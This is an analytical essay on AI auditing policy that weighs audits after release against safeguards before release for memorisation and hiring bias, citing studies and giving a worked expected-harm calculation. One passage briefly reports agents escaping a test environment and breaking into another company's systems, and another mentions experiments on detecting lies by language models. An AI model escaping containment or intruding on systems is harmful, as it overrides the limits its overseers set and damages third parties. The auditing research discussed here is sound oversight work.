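John McDermid, who works on safety-critical systems at the University of York, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023) that regulators can let a system into use and judge it afterwards if people can easily detect a fault and quickly put it right, for example by paying compensation. Aircraft need stricter approval in advance because nothing can put right a passenger's death. By this rule, the treatment of memorisation should depend on the text, since a company can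 pay a songwriter for copied lyrics but can't make a stranger's home address private again.

### The case for relying on later audits

Nobody can foresee every use of a general-purpose model. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, told the committee that developers can't assess some risks until people use the system. Her example was the effect on jobs, which nobody can fully understand until models have been part of the economy for some time. Biases that form during use can't be assessed beforehand either.

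This is true, but it is a weaker excuse than it seems, because developers already know that large models memorise repeated text and that employers use models to screen CVs. McDermid said that most of the unsafe systems he had seen were bad from the concept stage. Auditors who examine a model after release also tend to look where people already expect trouble. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) notes that prominent audits examine high-stakes uses such as hiring and child protection, and that laws also target specified uses. The study sampled everyday activities instead. Without a search that wide, auditors can miss the same uses the developer missed.

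Outsiders find faults that developers overlook or have reason not to report. *Gender Shades* (2018), an audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, found that commercial software for classifying faces made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a second test a year later. The companies named in the audit had substantially reduced their errors on darker-skinned women, but a company left out of the audit had not. The comparison involves only a few companies, but it suggests that publicity led the named companies to improve, and that companies outside the audit may learn little from it.

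*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) gives two more examples. Twitter stopped using its image-cropping algorithm for most previews after acknowledging a problem with bias, and invited outsiders to look for more. In the Netherlands, external audits found that a risk-profiling algorithm used in checks on student grants was discriminatory. The responsible agency had used it from 2012 to 2023, so the discovery came very late for some students.

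Outside auditors also depend on the developer's honesty. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated a developer who cheats by reporting the model's answer to a different input. Auditors who saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than chance at detecting this, however many queries they made. Auditors who could also see the model's raw scores and internal layers did better.

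An ordinary gap between two groups was much easier to measure from outside. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a gap that can range from 0 to 1, while access to the internals reduced it by at most 0.03. Goyal and colleagues used small classifiers with five input features, so these figures won't apply to chatbots. But access to the internals probably adds little for chatbots too, because a gap is a difference between average outputs, which the auditor already has.

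A company may also limit what outsiders can examine, so an audit can miss problems the company has reason to hide. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven agreed questions. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

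Safeguards can also make a model worse. Differentially private pretraining left VaultGemma only about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. Later hiring models began to favour Black names, possibly because developers had overcorrected. Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai warned the Lords committee that very demanding tests before release would favour the few companies able to pay for them.

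These are good objections to some safeguards, but not to all. Removing duplicate text reduces memorisation and can improve a model. A repair after release can overcorrect just as easily as one before it. On competition, McDermid replied that published safety ratings encourage carmakers to compete for better scores. An inexpensive test with published results is unlikely to drive a small developer out of the market, whereas a requirement to pretrain every model with differential privacy might.

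### The case for acting earlier

The best reason to act early is that some harm is permanent. This argument applies most clearly to private information and to any fault in open weights. It is weaker for a hosted chatbot that recites a song, because the company can block the output and pay for past copying. Biased hiring falls somewhere in between, because a rejected applicant could receive compensation, but only if someone discovers the bias and still has the records to identify who lost out.

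Developers also can't create some evidence after release. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) warn in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* that once a system is in use, tracing a problem to its source can be difficult or impossible. McDermid gave an example from ordinary software. When the UK's air traffic control system failed in 2014, its designers found the fault in 45 minutes because they had built the system to be analysable. If they had only restarted it, it would have failed again in the same way.

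Nobody can yet diagnose a language model from its weights alone, so training records matter more. If a developer didn't plant canaries, log the order of the data or save copies of the model during training, it may have to retrain the model to get comparable evidence. Paired tests and extraction tests need no such preparation. Preparation matters most for showing that a model was trained on a particular text or why it became biased.

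A further argument is that later audits leave the work of finding problems to the people affected, or to volunteers acting for them. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over more than a year looking for bias audits published under New York City's hiring law, and found 116 in 44 reports. Some companies had overwritten old reports by posting new ones at the same web address. An ordinary job applicant could hardly do this work. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, add that independent auditors usually lack legal protection and can face retaliation from the companies they study.

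The law can make companies pay for audits, as New York does, but an auditor chosen and paid by a company has a reason to please it. The EU's Digital Services Act partly addresses this problem for large online platforms. Cen and Alur note that it stops an auditor from auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row, but that is still a long time to depend on one client.

### An illustrative calculation

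To illustrate how the two approaches combine, suppose a model has a 20% chance of a serious fault, and a safeguard reduces this to 5%. An uncorrected fault does 100% of the possible harm. Suppose also that an audit catches 80% of faults, but only after a quarter of that harm is done, and that the developer then repairs the model completely.

When there is a fault, the audit leaves 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 100% = 40% of the harm. Multiplying by the chance of a fault gives the expected harm:

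| Measures | Chance of a fault | Harm left if there is a fault | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| Audit alone | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| Safeguard alone | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| Both | 5% | 40% | 2% |

If nobody can repair the fault, as with an address leaked in weights that people have already downloaded, an audit alone leaves the full 20%, while the safeguard leaves 5% with or without an audit.

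With these numbers, a better audit alone won't easily beat the safeguard. Even an audit that catches every fault after a quarter of the harm is done only matches the safeguard, at 5%. An audit that catches 80% of faults would have to catch them before about 6% of the harm is done to match it.

The ranking changes more easily if the safeguard is weaker than the developer thinks. Suppose it has no effect on a fifth of possible faults because nobody foresaw them. The safeguard alone then leaves 20% × (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2) = 8%, the same as the audit alone. If more than a fifth are unforeseen, the audit alone is better. The argument about unforeseen uses is therefore serious, but it favours using both measures over using only an audit.

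A safeguard's drawbacks can also affect whether a later audit can replace it. The safeguard reduces expected harm by 15 percentage points without an audit, but by only 6 with one. If its drawbacks are as bad as 10 points of harm, it is worth having only when there is no audit. Audits are therefore most likely to replace safeguards with large drawbacks, such as private pretraining. Safeguards with small drawbacks, such as removing duplicates, remain worthwhile.

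The 2% for both measures is right only if the audit is as good at finding faults the safeguard missed as it is at finding others. It may be worse, since the copies that get past a filter are harder to recognise. If the audit catches only 40% of the remaining faults, the two measures together leave 3.5%.

### When nobody acts on an audit

The calculation also assumes that developers repair every fault the audit finds. If they repair only half, the audit alone leaves 14% expected harm instead of 8%.

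Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with work by journalists, regulators, law firms and others. They found that only some audits led to accountability, and that academic audits rarely came with demands for specific changes. Among studies that tested products, models or algorithms, only 14% mentioned accountability in their abstracts. By contrast, the non-profit law firm Foxglove brought cases and campaigns that helped end the use of two UK algorithms, one for grading school exams and one for sorting visa applications.

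*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same review, noting that audits outside universities often lead to sanctions and changes, such as the UK data-protection regulator's fine against TikTok over its use of children's data. The two accounts are compatible, since audits seem to achieve most when the auditor can impose a penalty, go to court or attract publicity. The review may also undercount the effects of academic work, which can take years to appear.

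Cen and Alur list a maximum penalty of $1,500 per violation under New York's hiring law, compared with 6% of a company's annual worldwide turnover under the Digital Services Act. The state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible department has since promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

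A poor audit can be worse than none if people trust it. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) uses the term "audit washing" for an audit that lends credibility to an inadequate system. In the illustrative calculation, expected harm rises from 5% to 20% if a developer drops the safeguard because it expects an audit, and the audit then catches nothing.

*Applied and Filtered* (2026) shows that even an honest audit can miss problems. Women made up 51.5% of the people registered with Barcelona's public employment agency and 49.8% of those hired, which suggests no significant disparity. But when the researchers examined each step, they found five disparities. For example, the ratio between the sexes' shortlisting rates was 0.79 for jobs with mid-range salaries and 0.76 for full-time jobs, both below the four-fifths threshold. Missing data can also hide problems. Gerchick and colleagues found that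 many of the tools audited in New York could be breaking the four-fifths rule after accounting for applicants whose sex or race was not recorded.

### Auditing the provider, the model and the application

A three-layer approach divides auditing according to who controls what. A governance audit examines how the provider, the company that develops the model, obtains data, who is responsible for risks, and whether staff follow the procedures. The auditor needs documents and access to employees. A model audit tests the model after pretraining and before release, and requires access to the model and its training data. An application audit examines a product that uses the model, such as a CV screener, both before launch and in use. It checks whether the product's purpose is lawful and how the product affects different people. Access to outputs is often enough.

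Each audit should inform the others. If a model audit finds that the model recites contact details, anyone auditing a customer-service chatbot built on it knows to test for that. Records from the chatbot then go back to the developer, and the governance audit checks that the developer uses them.

Memorisation mostly belongs in the model audit, because the memorised text is stored in the weights, which every product built on the model uses. Hiring bias depends heavily on the job, the prompt and how many candidates advance, so a model audit can give only an early warning. This approach works only if companies share their findings, because an employer that never receives the model audit has to start from nothing. No established body exists to coordinate the three audits.

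Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, describe how a company can audit its own system before launch. Employees outside the product team carry out the audit in five stages. The paper illustrates them with two invented projects, one of which is a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile:

1. **Scoping.** The auditors review what the system is for and whom it could harm. The product team supplies its requirements and states the principles it has to meet.
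2. **Mapping.** They record who built each part and list the ways it could fail. The booth might not work for autistic people, or for people from cultures where smiling in photographs is less usual.
3. **Artefact collection.** They gather the development records, including a datasheet on where the data came from and a model card on how well the model works for different groups. If records are missing, they can require the team to write them.
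4. **Testing.** They try to cause the failures on their list, and rank each risk by its likelihood and severity.
5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the company's principles and agree repairs with the engineers. For the booth, these might include training on more varied faces or leaving the automatic trigger off by default.

The records go into a design history file, an idea borrowed from medical devices, so that someone can later reconstruct the main decisions. The auditors can also recommend stopping a project. In the other invented example, the company might cancel a tool that screens for child abuse because a mistake could separate a family or leave a child in danger.

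This seems a sensible way to preserve evidence, but invented examples can't show that it prevents harm. Internal auditors also share interests with the company they audit. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that this could turn an audit into reputation management, and regard internal audits as one part of a wider system of checks.

### A schedule for memorisation and bias

For a language model, the three layers and the internal audit lead to a schedule like this:

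| Stage | What to do | Who does it | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Record data sources and versions. Remove duplicates. Pick canaries at random and keep the unused candidates. Decide which gaps between groups would be unacceptable. | The data team, with internal auditors holding the canary list | Staff time and computing for deduplication; canaries cost very little |
| During training | Log the data order and settings. Save copies of the model. Measure canaries and try to extract sensitive text. | The training team | Storage and some computing |
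| Before release | Run extraction tests without filters. Run paired tests for each important use. Give outsiders time to test, then publish the results and what the tests could have missed. | Internal auditors, then independent ones | Fees, computing and perhaps a delayed launch |
| In use | Check real decisions for each job and group. Repeat tests after updates. Accept reports from users, and publish faults and repairs. | The company using the model checks decisions; the developer repairs the model; outside auditors check both | Continuing staff and audit costs, data protection, and greater exposure to lawsuits |

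The developer should start with the safeguards it can't add later. Keeping records and planting canaries costs little compared with training a large model, so even a small developer has little reason to skip them. Private training makes most sense for fine-tuning on medical or financial records, where a leak would do permanent harm.

Tests before release can cost much more than keeping records. Detecting a one-point hiring gap took about 3,900 pairs in the earlier example, and a developer can't afford to test that many for every occupation and language. It could test the most common and most serious uses first, and tell customers which ones it left out so they know where they need to do their own tests.

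The agreement with outside auditors should cover their access to the model, how many queries they can make and how much computing they get. For bias, Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that extra queries can often make up for a lack of internal access. Extra queries usually weren't enough in their experiment on detecting lies by language models. On average, 100 transcripts with access to one internal layer gave an AUC of 0.92, while 3,000 transcripts without internal access gave 0.90. An auditor who suspects the developer of manipulating the answers therefore needs more than a large query allowance.

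Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing reports in a standard format in a central archive and preserving old ones. A regulator could run the archive with far less effort than researchers spend searching company websites. Developers should keep canaries secret until the tests are over, since publishing them could put copies into other training data. They can give the list to an independent auditor in advance, so that nobody can change it after seeing the results.

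An employer that buys a hiring tool can't do the work that belongs before or during training. But it can require the developer's records and test results as a condition of purchase, run paired tests with its own prompts and job descriptions, and keep the data needed to compare real decisions. If the developer withholds its records, the employer can still measure a gap between groups, but it may not be able to find the cause or get the model repaired.
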